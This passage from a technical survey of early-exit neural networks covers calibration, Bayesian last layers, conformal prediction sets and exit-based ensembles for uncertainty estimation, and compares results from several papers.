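| 3 | 9.4 | 59.1 | +0.37 | 9.0 | 80.5 | +0.16 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 47.2 | +0.46 | 4.3 | 72.1 | +0.22 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 45.7 | +0.48 | 3.3 | 69.8 | +0.21 |
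| 6 | 1.7 | 43.9 | +0.45 | 1.9 | 65.3 | +0.18 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 44.8 | +0.47 | 2.4 | 72.6 | +0.15 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 26.7 | +0.40 | 24.8 | 42.2 | +0.11 |

The biases almost certainly describe only the images that stop at each exit. Exit 5 classifies 73% of the whole test set correctly, and mean confidence cannot exceed 1, so its bias on the whole set could be at most 0.27.

The later exits look so much worse because the first exit removes most of the easy images. An exit can be perfectly calibrated on the whole test set yet overconfident on the images that remain. Suppose exit 2 would give a confidence of 0.9 to 100 images and get 90 of them right. If 80 of those images have already left at exit 1, including 78 that exit 2 would have got right, exit 2 gets only 12 of the remaining 20 right. Its accuracy on those 20 is 60%, although its confidence is still 0.9.

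The same effect may explain why temperature scaling did little for RANet, reducing the bias at exit 5 only from 0.48 to 0.40. Temperature scaling is a standard calibration method that divides an exit's logits by a constant T, chosen on held-out images. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. A value of T that works for images overall may not work for the hard ones that reach exit 5.

Early exits lowered the accuracy of the final answers less than the biases suggest. About 7% of all test images left at exit 1 with a wrong answer, but later exits would have misclassified many of them too. Weighting the accuracies in the table by the share of images leaving at each exit gives 73.7% for the early-exit network, against 74.3% when every image runs to the last exit.

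With MixUp, the same calculation gives 76.5%, but far fewer images stopped early, so average computation rose from about 32 to 48 million operations per image. Raising the threshold on the original network would also have sent more images to later layers, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from calibration.

### A Bayesian last layer at every exit

Another remedy is to lower an exit's confidence when the training data provides little information about the image. *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (Meronen, Trapp and colleagues, 2024) does this for an MSDNet without retraining it. Ordinary training finds a single set of weights, although many others would fit the data almost as well. A Bayesian treatment puts a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions. This requires too much computation for a whole network, so the method keeps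 the blocks fixed and applies the Bayesian treatment only to the last linear layer of each exit, which turns the features φ into logits.

They use the Laplace approximation, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights. Its width comes from the curvature of the training loss. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, and wide where the loss is flat. For a given image, this gives a distribution over the logits, with the ordinary logits as its mean and a covariance of

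(φᵀVφ) · U

where V and U are matrices calculated in advance. The factor φᵀVφ is a single number, which is large if φ points in a direction that the training features rarely take.

The method then draws 50 sets of logits, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. Suppose there are two classes and one class's logit is 3 higher than the other's, which gives an ordinary confidence of 0.95. If the uncertain weights make differences of −1 and 7 equally likely, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.999, which average 0.63. The predicted class is the same, but its confidence no longer passes a threshold of 0.8. Each exit has its own temperature and its own setting for how widely the weights may vary, both chosen on held-out images.

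The second part of the method averages over exits. At exit k, the network uses

p_avg = (w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where wₘ is the amount of computation needed to reach exit m. In the smallest CIFAR-100 network, the weights are in the ratio 7 : 14 : 26 : 38. If the first three exits give "tiger" probabilities of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.9, the average at exit 3 is 0.68. Exit 3 alone would have stopped there at a threshold of 0.8, but the doubts of the earlier exits keep the computation going.

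Averaging takes almost no extra computation, because the earlier predictions already exist. Sampling the logits in the obvious way takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of classes, reaching about 435 million per exit for 1,000 classes. Meronen and colleagues cut this to about 0.1 million, plus a term that depends on the number of features, by doing most of the computation before test time.

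The table shows the separate effects of the two parts, averaged over a range of computing budgets. All figures are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-100, large network: accuracy | ECE | ImageNet, small network: accuracy | ECE | ImageNet, large network: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MSDNet | 75.36 | 17.8 | 68.15 | 1.9 | 74.33 | 5.0 |
| Bayesian last layers | 75.32 | 7.5 | 68.10 | 1.5 | 74.29 | 2.0 |
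| Averaging over exits | 76.32 | 6.1 | 68.27 | 5.5 | 74.82 | 2.8 |
| Both | 76.34 | 2.5 | 68.31 | 5.2 | 74.80 | 3.2 |

The Bayesian layers improved calibration but slightly lowered accuracy in all nine networks tested, three sizes each for CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Caltech-256 (a set of photographs in 257 classes). The accuracy gains came from averaging. The small ImageNet network was already well calibrated, and averaging made its calibration worse, probably by lowering confidences that were about right.

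Meronen and colleagues also tested the stopping decisions alone. They used their method's confidences to decide where each CIFAR-100 image should stop, but took the answers from the plain network. Accuracy fell between the plain network's and the full method's, so part of the full method's gain came from stopping in better places. The test doesn't show whether calibration was responsible, because averaging over exits also changes how images rank by confidence.

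### Calibration or ranking

Stopping well depends on sending the right images to later exits, and calibration does not ensure that. For example, a network with two exits might be tested on 100 images. The first exit gets 70 right, and the second gets the same 70 right plus 20 more.

Suppose exit 1 gives every image a confidence of 0.70 and classifies 70% of them correctly. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate one image from another. If the budget allows half the images to continue to a later exit, the network has to pick them at random. Out of 100 images, on average 35 of the 50 that stop and 45 of the 50 that continue are classified correctly, so accuracy is 80%.

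Now suppose exit 1 gives a confidence of 0.60 to each of its right answers and 0.55 to each of its wrong ones. Its calibration is very poor, with an ECE of 44.5% if the two values fall in different bins. But a threshold of 0.58 passes on exactly the 30 inputs that exit 1 got wrong, and accuracy rises to 90% with less computation.

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues found similar effects in real networks in *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration* (2025), which they expanded in 2026 as *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*. In one experiment, they calibrated an MSDNet on CIFAR-100, then deliberately miscalibrated it by multiplying every exit's temperature by 3 or 0.3. The version with a factor of 0.3 was overconfident, but more accurate than the calibrated one for the same amount of computation.

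In another experiment, they distorted the confidences without changing their order at any exit. Calibration became much worse, but accuracy at each computing budget did not change. This was inevitable because they reset the thresholds for each version so that the planned share of images left at each exit, which meant that only the order of the confidences mattered. With a threshold fixed in advance at 0.8, as in the RANet table, the same distortion would change which images leave at each exit. Calibration therefore matters more to an engineer who picks 0.8 because it should mean an 80% chance of being correct than to one who tunes thresholds on held-out images.

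Unlike the order-preserving distortion, a change in temperature can alter how images rank by confidence. Kubaty and colleagues give an example with four classes. Image A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the others. At a temperature of 1, A has the higher confidence. At 0.3, A's confidence is 0.59 and B's is 0.77, because confidence depends more on the gap between the top class and the runner-up when the temperature is low. That may be why the overconfident network did better, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

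Sending on every image that an exit gets wrong would waste computation, because later exits get some of them wrong too. In the two-exit example, the last exit is also wrong on 10 of the 30 images that exit 1 gets wrong. So Kubaty and colleagues count stopping as correct if the current answer is right or if no later exit would be right. They measure how well an exit's confidence predicts this with an AUROC, which I call the stopping AUROC in the table below. They also train a small network at each exit to predict whether stopping is correct. Its inputs are the probabilities that this exit and the earlier ones give to this exit's five leading classes. These networks add about 0.001% to the computation.

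The table gives results in per cent for a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet. The accuracy columns cover three computing budgets, each given as a share of the full computation.

| What decides when to stop | Accuracy at 25% | Accuracy at 50% | Accuracy at 75% | ECE | Stopping AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 48.2 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 13 | 73 |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 48.9 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 2 | 74 |
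| Small network that predicts whether the answer is right | 49.1 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 1 | 76 |
| Small network that predicts whether to stop | 50.7 | 64.1 | 67.0 | 26 | 78 |

The third row is an important control because its small networks have the same design as those in the fourth row. The third-row networks achieved excellent calibration but only part of the gain, so the rest must come from taking later exits into account. The high ECE in the fourth row is expected, because an image that later exits would also misclassify should get a high stopping score even though its answer is wrong. The stopping score is therefore not an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

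These results show that ECE is a poor way to choose between early-exit networks, but not that calibration is harmful, since temperature scaling usually helped a little as well. The results of Meronen and colleagues also count against using ECE this way, because their Bayesian layers more than halved the ECE on CIFAR-100 without improving accuracy.

### Prediction sets

An exit can return a set of labels that should contain the correct one, instead of a single label with a confidence. Coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the correct label. Conformal prediction uses the scores of any trained classifier to build sets with a guaranteed coverage of at least 1 − α, where α is the acceptable error rate.

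One common score is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to a label, so unlikely labels have high scores. The method calculates the score of the correct label for each of n held-out images and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label with a score of at most q.

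With 19 held-out images and α = 0.1, q is the 18th smallest score. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the held-out images, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks when added to their scores, so it is at most q with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%. If q is 2.0, the set contains every label whose predicted probability is at least 0.135.

The guarantee holds on average over images and over choices of held-out data. In *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, Habib and Shihab (2026) repeated the calibration many times on a text-classification task with a target coverage of 90%. With 100 held-out examples, coverage averaged 90.5% but fell to 84.1% in the worst case. With 1,500 examples, the worst case was 88.8%.

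### Why five exits at 95% can give 75%

If we calibrate a prediction set at each exit, the guarantee for each set applies only when the exit is chosen in advance. If the network instead stops at the first exit whose set contains a single label, the choice of exit depends on the image, and the errors of different exits can add up.

Habib and Shihab prove this with a construction. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and the correct one is always 1. Each of L exits returns the wrong set {0} on a fraction α of the inputs, with no overlap between exits, and returns {0, 1} on the rest. Any one exit covers the correct label with probability 1 − α. But an exit returns a single-label set only when it is wrong, so the stopping rule selects every error, and coverage is 1 − Lα.

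In a network with five exits and α = 0.05, exit 1 might be wrong on inputs 1 to 5 out of 100, exit 2 on inputs 6 to 10, and so on up to input 25. Each exit then covers 95 inputs, but the network as a whole covers only 75.

The exits of a real network share a backbone and tend to fail on the same inputs, which limits how far coverage falls below its target. Habib and Shihab tested both BERT and DistilBERT on four language tasks. Stopping at the first exit with a suitable prediction set gave an average coverage of 81.4%, against a target of 90%.

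The standard Bonferroni correction calibrates each exit at an error rate of α/L, so the errors add up to at most α even if they all fall on different inputs. This makes the sets larger, and with many exits the method can fail completely. For 24 exits, 100 held-out images and α = 0.1, the required position in the sorted list is 101, but the list has only 100 entries, so every set must contain every label.

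### Sets that can only shrink

*Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (Jazbec, Forré and colleagues, 2023) tries to fix another defect of separate sets. A label excluded at one exit may reappear at the next, so a decision based on the early set may turn out to be unjustified. Keeping only the labels that have survived every exit so far makes the sets nested, but a correct label excluded at one exit is then missing from all later sets. In the paper's experiments, the coverage of ordinary sets nested this way fell with depth.

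Their solution borrows from statistical methods that allow people to check results repeatedly while data arrives. For each label y, it calculates a product over the exits so far:

Rₜ(y) = ∏ pₗ(y | x) / p(y | x, Wₗ), with l running from 1 to t

In Rₜ(y), the numerator is exit l's prediction averaged over its uncertain weights, as in a Bayesian last layer. The denominator is the prediction from one random draw of those weights, Wₗ. The network discards y once Rₜ(y) exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

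In the ideal version, the weights come from a distribution that has been updated with the test image and its correct label. The update multiplies the probability of each W by p(y | x, W) / pₗ(y | x). This cancels the corresponding factor in the product, so each factor averages 1 for the correct label. The product for that label is non-negative, starts at 1 and keeps the same average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The correct label is therefore kept at every exit with probability at least 1 − α, wherever the network stops.

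A real system does not know the correct label, so it has to draw the weights from the distribution based on training data alone. Jazbec and colleagues prove that this raises the limit on the error rate from α to

α + √(1 − exp(−D))

where D adds up, over the exits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two weight distributions, a measure of how much the missing update would have changed them. The limit is sensitive to small changes. With five exits and a divergence of only 0.001 at each, it rises from 5% to about 12%. Actual coverage may be much better, and in the experiments it mostly stayed high, but the formal guarantee is weak. The sets were also larger than ordinary ones, especially at the first exits.

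### One threshold for the whole path

Habib and Shihab obtain nested sets with an exact guarantee by calibrating all the exits together. Each label's score at exit k is the worst score it has received so far:

A_k(x, y) = max of r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y)

Here rⱼ is the ordinary score at exit j, and A_k is the worst score up to exit k. The method calculates the worst score over all L exits for the correct label of each held-out image, and takes one threshold q from this list. The set at exit k contains the labels for which A_k is at most q. Since A_k never falls from one exit to the next, every earlier set contains the final one. The final set is an ordinary conformal set with coverage of at least 1 − α, so every earlier set also has coverage of at least 1 − α.

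In the example of the dog on the sofa, the scores for "dog" at the three exits are 0.89, 0.34 and 0.07. If the probabilities for "cat" are 0.48, 0.20 and 0.05, its scores are 0.73, 1.61 and 3.00. With q = 2.0, the sets at the first two exits are {cat, dog} and the set at the last is {dog}, so a network that stops early returns "cat" as well as the correct label.

The stopping rule may use any information except the correct label. Operators can therefore change the permitted set size, or stop earlier when the system is busy, without recalibrating. They must recalibrate if they change the network, its scores or its exits.

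The table compares the methods at a target coverage of 90%. The text results are averages over the eight combinations of task and network. The image results are for a vision transformer with 24 exits on CIFAR-100, with 500 held-out images. In the image results, the last method stops at the first exit that gives a set of at most four labels. Time is shown as a percentage of the time for a full pass.

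| Method | Text: coverage (%) | Text: labels per set | Text: time | Images: labels per set | Images: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets, no correction | 81.4 | 1.22 | 51 | – | – |
| Bonferroni | 95.4 | 1.71 | 79 | 4.05 | 78 |
| Nested sets (Jazbec and colleagues) | 91.1 | 1.54 | 76 | 3.54 | 71 |
| MinSE, a general method for choosing among conformal sets | 90.3 | 1.40 | 70 | 3.18 | 65 |
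| One threshold (Habib and Shihab) | 90.1 | 1.41 | 71 | 2.76 | 57 |

On the text tasks, the single threshold was no better than MinSE. It did better than MinSE when there were many exits and few held-out images. With 100 held-out images, going from 4 to 24 exits increased the single threshold's average set from 3.02 to 3.11 labels, while MinSE's grew by 0.81 labels.

Because the method takes the worst score across exits, one poor early exit can raise the threshold for all the others. On the text tasks, this added only 0.01 to 0.08 labels per prediction set compared with calibrating the last exit alone. The method was useless for language models that choose the next token from a large vocabulary. The average set there had more than 7,000 tokens, and almost every input needed the full network.

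Good coverage also does not mean that single-label answers are reliable. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, BERT's prediction sets had 90.1% coverage, but 51% of them contained both answers and so could not be wrong. The other 49% contained one answer, which was right only about 80% of the time.

Treating the two-answer sets as refusals to answer is selective prediction, in which a system answers only some inputs and is judged by its accuracy on those. This needs its own guarantee. Habib and Shihab offer a version that divides the permitted error between early single answers and the sets used for everything else. With 10% error permitted in total, allowing 2% for early answers let the system answer 18% of inputs early, and 4.1% of those answers were wrong. Allowing 8% raised these figures to 47% and 7.9%.

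### When familiar classes look different

All of these thresholds come from held-out data that resembles the training data. To test a network on data that differs from its training data, Kubaty and colleagues used DomainNet, which has the same classes in six styles. They trained a ResNet-34 with several exits on photographs and tested it on the other styles. The ECE is averaged over the exits, and all figures are percentages.

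| Test images | Accuracy at 25% of the computation | Accuracy at 75% | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 58.2 | 78.9 | 21 | 2 |
| Clip art | 18.2 | 36.0 | 4 | 18 |
| Paintings | 17.6 | 33.7 | 4 | 20 |
| Sketches | 9.3 | 22.5 | 4 | 23 |
| Infographics | 5.7 | 14.4 | 11 | 31 |
| Quick drawings | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16 | 34 |

Temperature scaling corrected the calibration on photographs but worsened it on every other style. The paper's text describes this as an improvement, but its figures show the opposite. The original network was probably underconfident on photographs because its training included MixUp. When accuracy fell on the new styles, its low confidence happened to match the lower accuracy. Scaling raised the confidence to match the accuracy on photographs, which left the network overconfident on every other style.

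Early exits also seem to lose more accuracy than late ones when the images are not photographs. On photographs, the network's accuracy with a quarter of the computation was 74% of its accuracy with three-quarters. This ratio was about half on clip art and paintings, and about 40% on sketches. Blur and noise could well have a similar effect, but DomainNet does not cover them.

This is a reason to adapt the thresholds to the images, so that fewer images exit early when the style is unfamiliar. Such thresholds are hard to choose without labels. A system can adjust them on unlabelled sketches until the planned share leaves at each exit, but this only controls the amount of computation and doesn't show how many answers are right.

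Conformal guarantees can hold under one kind of shift, a change in the proportions of known groups. In a test on BoolQ, Habib and Shihab tripled the weight of the hardest group. Coverage within that group was 81.1% with a shared threshold and 89.5% when each group was calibrated separately. Separate calibration works only if each group has enough held-out examples and the inputs within each group stay the same, so it does not help with a new style of picture.

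### When no label is right

These guarantees do not hold for OOD inputs from a new class. The conformal argument assumes that the new input's score is equally likely to take any rank among the held-out scores, and there is no reason to expect this of an input from another distribution. The classifier also has no correct label to include in its set, so a digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe is wrong whether it returns {3} or all ten digits.

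An empty set could serve as a warning that an input is unfamiliar, but ordinary conformal sets are not reliably empty on such inputs. With a threshold of q = 2.0, an exit that gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1 returns an empty set, because every score is 2.3. But an exit that gives the shoe a 0.95 probability of being a 3 returns {3}. Habib and Shihab's method also replaces an empty final set with the set of all labels, which protects coverage on familiar inputs but removes the warning.

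Jazbec and colleagues treat an empty prediction set as a sign of novelty. Their approximation is poor for inputs unlike the training data, so the sets for those inputs should eventually become empty. In simple regression problems, where the network predicts a number and the sets are intervals, the sets quickly became empty for inputs far outside the training range. In a gap between regions of training data, however, the intervals were narrower than in the regions themselves, which wrongly suggested greater certainty. The uncertainty in the last-layer weights was higher in the gap, so it could serve as a separate warning.

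The Bayesian layers of Meronen and colleagues have a similar limit. They lower the confidence when an image's features are unusual, which does not help if feature collapse has given an image of a shoe features similar to those of the digit 3.

The stopping score of Kubaty and colleagues is even less suited to novelty detection. If a network trained on digits is shown a shoe, no later exit can classify it correctly, so by their definition the best decision is to stop at once. A perfect stopping score would therefore be as high for the shoe as for an easy digit.

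## Disagreement among exits as a measure of uncertainty

Stopping rules mostly use one exit at a time, but disagreement among exits can also measure uncertainty. An early-exit ensemble runs the whole network once, averages the softmax outputs of all the exits, and calculates uncertainty from the average or from the spread around it. Despite the name, no input exits early. The method is meant to replace a deep ensemble of separately trained networks while using less computation.

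### Splitting the entropy

Suppose L exits give the predictions p₁ to p_L, and p̄ is their average. The entropy of the average, known as the predictive entropy, is

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) · log p̄(c)

where c runs over the classes. It splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/L) Σₗ H(pₗ) + I

I = (1/L) Σₗ Σ_c pₗ(c) · log( pₗ(c) / p̄(c) )

The first part is the mean entropy of the exits' predictions, which is high when the individual predictions are uncertain. The second part, I, is the mutual information between the predicted label and the exit that predicts it. It is zero when all the exits give the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

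Suppose a network has two exits and two classes. If one exit gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each exit has an entropy of 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 is disagreement. If both exits give (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 0.693, but there is no disagreement. In a deep ensemble, people usually interpret the first pattern as epistemic uncertainty, because networks that fit the training data equally well give different predictions for this input. They interpret the second as aleatoric uncertainty, as with the digit halfway between a 4 and a 9.

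That reading is less secure than the formula suggests. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2023) reports that current methods cannot adequately separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in classification. It cites evidence that estimates of the two tend to rise and fall together, and that high aleatoric uncertainty can hide epistemic uncertainty. This can happen because the total cannot exceed log C for C classes, so disagreement cannot exceed log C minus the mean entropy of the exits. If the exits in a two-class problem have a mean entropy of 0.6 nats, disagreement can be at most about 0.09 nats, however unusual the input is.

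### Weak exits

The case for using exits in place of separate networks rests on an analogy with deep ensembles. Members of a deep ensemble are all fairly accurate, and they make different mistakes because they started from different random weights. Training brings their predictions together on familiar inputs, but nothing makes them agree on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement is a sign of novelty. The exits of one network are also classifiers trained on the same data. For the analogy to hold, they must be accurate enough for their disagreement to be informative, and their errors must not be too similar.

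Early exits often fail the first condition. The early-exit ensemble that later papers compare against, from *Early Exit Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Qendro et al., 2021), adds fully connected layers to strengthen the early exits. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) tested how much those layers matter on a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Two early exits without extra layers had accuracies of 60% and 71%, against 84% at the last exit. An ensemble with lightweight early exits had an F1 score of 78%, below the 83% of the same network with one output. (F1 balances missed cases against false ones, and here it is close to accuracy.) With the fully connected layers, the ensemble reached 85%, but the layers added 397,000 parameters.

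Weak exits also distort the disagreement score. In the earlier example of the dog on the sofa, the three exits gave "dog" probabilities of 0.41, 0.71 and 0.93, and "cat" 0.48, 0.20 and 0.05. If all the other classes count as one, the total entropy is 0.80 nats and the disagreement is 0.12. But the dog is a familiar animal in an awkward pose, and the exits differ only because the first one is not good enough to recognise it. If all three exits gave identical probabilities for a photograph of a shoe, with 0.95 for "dog", their disagreement would be zero, and the score would rank the dog as more novel than the shoe.

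One remedy is to learn how much weight to give each exit. *SAE* (Ferianc, Fan and Rodrigues, 2024) learns a probability distribution over the right depth together with the network's parameters, and its prediction is a weighted average over the exits. The learned weights strongly favoured the deeper exits on Tiny ImageNet, which was hard for the network used, and were more even on three easier medical datasets. Giving poor exits less weight helps the average prediction, but on a hard task the remaining disagreement is mainly among the late exits, which share most of their layers.

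### Shared weights and correlated errors

The second condition is that the exits make different errors. If L predictions have errors with the same variance σ² and each pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

σ² · [ r + (1 − r) / L ]

Averaging five independent predictions cuts the variance to 20% of its original value. If the predictions have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging five cuts the variance only to 84%, and adding more exits cannot bring it below 80%.

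Exits on one backbone are probably fairly highly correlated, since every exit after block 1 depends on what block 1 computes. If that block gives a shoe the same features as a digit, the mistake affects every exit. A second network would have its own first block, which might give the shoe and the digit different features. But exits differ in depth, while the members of a deep ensemble usually do not. In the backdoor attack that Kaya and colleagues studied, the fourth exit was usually right on images that the last exit got wrong. Another full network with the same backdoor would probably have made the same error as the last exit.

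QUTE is designed to keep the differences between depths without the weak exits. During training, the network has early exits at several depths and an equal number of small classifiers, or heads, at the end. Before each batch of training images, the method copies the weights of one layer in each early exit into the matching head. After training, it removes the early exits and averages the heads' predictions. The copying seems to preserve useful variety. On Tiny ImageNet, the cross-entropy loss, or negative log-likelihood, was 3.81 with copying and 4.74 without it.

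However, all of QUTE's heads use the same final features, so feature collapse there affects all of them. An ensemble of real early exits is less vulnerable to this collapse.

### What averaging improves

*High Frequency EEG Artifact Detection with Uncertainty via Early Exit Paradigm* (Qendro, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) uses a network with five exits to find disturbances in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Chewing, eye movements and faulty electrodes produce signals that doctors can mistake for seizures. The data came from 213 patients, none of whom appeared in both the training and test sets. The network labelled each of the 2,500 time points in a ten-second recording as clean or disturbed.

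They compared the exits with Monte Carlo dropout, a common way of getting several predictions from one network. Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero. It is normally used only in training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at test time, so repeated passes give different predictions.

| Measure | One output | Monte Carlo dropout, five passes | Five exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score (%) | 84.0 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
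| Mean entropy when right | – | 0.243 | 0.278 |
| Mean entropy when wrong | – | 0.457 | 0.531 |
| Running time, relative to one output | 1 | 5.2 | 1.1 |

With both the exits and dropout, entropy was nearly twice as high on wrong answers as on right ones, so the exits were about as informative as dropout. They were also much faster. But Qendro and colleagues do not report entropy for the network with one output, although it can be computed from the softmax, so the experiment cannot show that the extra exits improved the uncertainty estimate.

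This network first compresses the recording and then restores its resolution step by step, with the exits on the restoring half. Its first exit therefore works at the coarsest resolution, the reverse of an ordinary convolutional network. In an example with a faulty electrode, the first exit had an F1 score of 92% and the last 84%. In an example with an eye movement, the first exit had 60% and the last 74%. A coarse resolution may be enough for some disturbances, though these are single examples.

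Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When Monte-Carlo Dropout Meets Multi-Exit*, combined the two approaches and included the missing control. Their method puts dropout only near the exits, so the backbone runs once and only the last few layers repeat. If the exits of a four-exit network together need 5% as much computation as the backbone, the network can make 20 predictions by running the backbone once and the exits five times, which takes 1.25 times the computation of one backbone pass. Running a single-exit network 20 times, with an exit that needs the same 5%, would take 21 times the computation of one backbone pass. Most of this saving comes from reusing the backbone's features, which a single-exit network with dropout only near its output could also do.

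The table gives their results on CIFAR-100, in per cent.

| Network | ResNet-18: accuracy | ResNet-18: ECE | VGG-19: accuracy | VGG-19: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 75.2 | 8.4 | 69.3 | 16.5 |
| One output with dropout | 75.8 | 6.9 | 69.6 | 13.1 |
| Several exits | 77.2 | 1.7 | 74.7 | 2.5 |
| Several exits with dropout | 77.6 | 1.4 | 74.7 | 1.7 |

Almost all of the improvement came with the exits, and dropout added little. Averaging may not be the cause, because the multi-exit networks were also trained by distillation between exits. Fan and colleagues then tried many confidence thresholds, with and without averaging, and reported the best result for each measure, so the accuracy and ECE in the same table row can come from different settings. They describe the calibration as similar to that of a deep ensemble, but did not test one.

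They mainly wanted to run such networks on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a task. On a small digit classifier with three dropout samples, their chip used 0.004 joules per image, while a graphics processor used 0.134.

### Comparisons with deep ensembles

Ghanathe and Wilton compared exits with deep ensembles of two networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and five networks for Tiny ImageNet.

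| Method | MNIST: F1 (%) | NLL | CIFAR-10: F1 (%) | NLL | Tiny ImageNet: F1 (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 91.0 | 0.29 | 83.4 | 0.52 | 35.1 | 5.34 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.6 | 0.38 | 86.7 | 0.40 | 33.2 | 2.84 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.1 | 0.23 | 87.7 | 0.37 | 41.4 | 3.44 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 93.9 | 0.27 | 85.4 | 0.45 | 43.0 | 2.53 |
| QUTE | 94.1 | 0.20 | 85.8 | 0.43 | 39.5 | 3.70 |

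Both exit-based methods improved on the single output in every column, but neither consistently matched the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, two ordinary networks did better than either method. The early-exit ensemble was clearly the best on Tiny ImageNet, where the single network was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 42%. Some of that gain may have come from training with extra exits, which can regularise a network.

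Ferianc and colleagues searched a wider range of designs. Besides adding exits, they let a network take up to four images at once and predict a label for each. At test time, all the inputs are copies of the same image, so the network gives several predictions for it. On Tiny ImageNet, a deep ensemble had the highest accuracy. The search found a design with several inputs and exits that came within 3% of that accuracy, had a 4% better ECE, and used less than a third of the ensemble's computation. The deep ensemble was also best on a set of blood-cell images, but a network with one input and several exits did best on chest X-rays.

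No combination of inputs and exits was best on every measure, even on one dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, two inputs and four exits gave the highest average accuracy, but four inputs and one exit gave the best calibration. One input and one exit, which is barely an ensemble, gave the blood-cell classifier its best average calibration.

Exits do not always save computing resources compared with separate networks. Ghanathe and Wilton ran their networks on microcontrollers, small chips that process one operation after another. On a speech task, a single network took 23 milliseconds, QUTE took 24, and two full networks took 45. The early-exit ensemble took 52 because of its large fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10, QUTE fitted into the memory of the smaller chip, but the deep ensemble and the early-exit ensemble did not. On the larger chip, QUTE's accuracy was 85%, against 88% for the deep ensemble.

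### Unfamiliar and damaged inputs

The same study measured how well each method separates correctly classified familiar inputs from OOD ones. G-ODIN, a later version of the ODIN detector, uses a single output. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Method | Digits against clothing | Ten spoken words against other words | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 7 | 90 | 88 |
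| Monte Carlo dropout | 48 | 89 | 89 |
| Deep ensemble | 78 | 91 | 92 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| QUTE | 84 | 91 | 91 |
| G-ODIN | 40 | 74 | 95 |

Exits show a large advantage only in the first column, where the single network's AUROC is oddly low at 7%. This means that the single network was nearly always more confident about clothing than about digits. If the figure is not a misprint, reversing the score would give 93%, higher than any other method in the column. In the other two columns, the ensembles are within two points of one another, and the specialised single-output detector is best on CIFAR-10.

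These results also provide little evidence about disagreement itself. Ghanathe and Wilton use the confidence of the averaged prediction, and Qendro and colleagues use its total entropy. Neither study reports the mutual information separately, so a gain could come from a better average prediction even if the spread between exits carried no extra information.

Exits were more clearly useful for detecting damaged inputs. Ghanathe and Wilton simulated a device whose camera or microphone deteriorates, and raised an alarm when average confidence over the last 100 predictions fell below a threshold. They scored the alarms by the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better). On damaged digits, QUTE and the early-exit ensemble both scored 0.63, compared with 0.55 for the deep ensemble and 0.54 for one output. On damaged speech, QUTE scored 0.61, the early-exit ensemble 0.58, the deep ensemble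 0.57 and one output 0.52.

Their explanation is that small networks are less overconfident when the input is damaged, and that early exits behave like small networks. They trained four ResNets of increasing size on CIFAR-10. On damaged images, the largest had an ECE of 43%, and the other three had between 25% and 28%. The smallest was slightly worse than the next two, so ECE did not rise steadily with size.

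Networks of different depths were also sensitive to different kinds of damage. Fog reduced the smallest network's average confidence by 30% and the largest's by 11%, while random noise reduced them by 7% and 13%. QUTE responded fairly strongly to both, with its confidence falling by 25% under fog and 20% under noise. This is some of the more direct evidence for combining depths, though it covers only two kinds of damage and compares separate networks instead of exits on one backbone.

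### When more exits stop helping

Adding an exit changes the training of the weights that all the exits share, whereas a deep ensemble can grow without harming its existing members. Ghanathe and Wilton varied the number of heads in QUTE from 2 to 10, using MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet. The negative log-likelihood improved up to 8 heads and became slightly worse at 10, while accuracy did not always rise with the number of heads. They conclude that with too many heads, the losses disturb the shared weights too much.

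QUTE reaches that point sooner than a plain multi-exit network because each head needs an early exit during training. With 10 heads, the backbone is trained on 21 losses, including the original output's. In *Adaptive AI*, Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) trained a MobileNetV2 with four exits on 100 ImageNet classes and saw no sign of conflict between the exits, even after 400 passes through the data. Joint training also gave better accuracy than adding the exits one at a time to a frozen backbone. However, four exits may be too few to cause conflict.

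### Extra computation near the threshold

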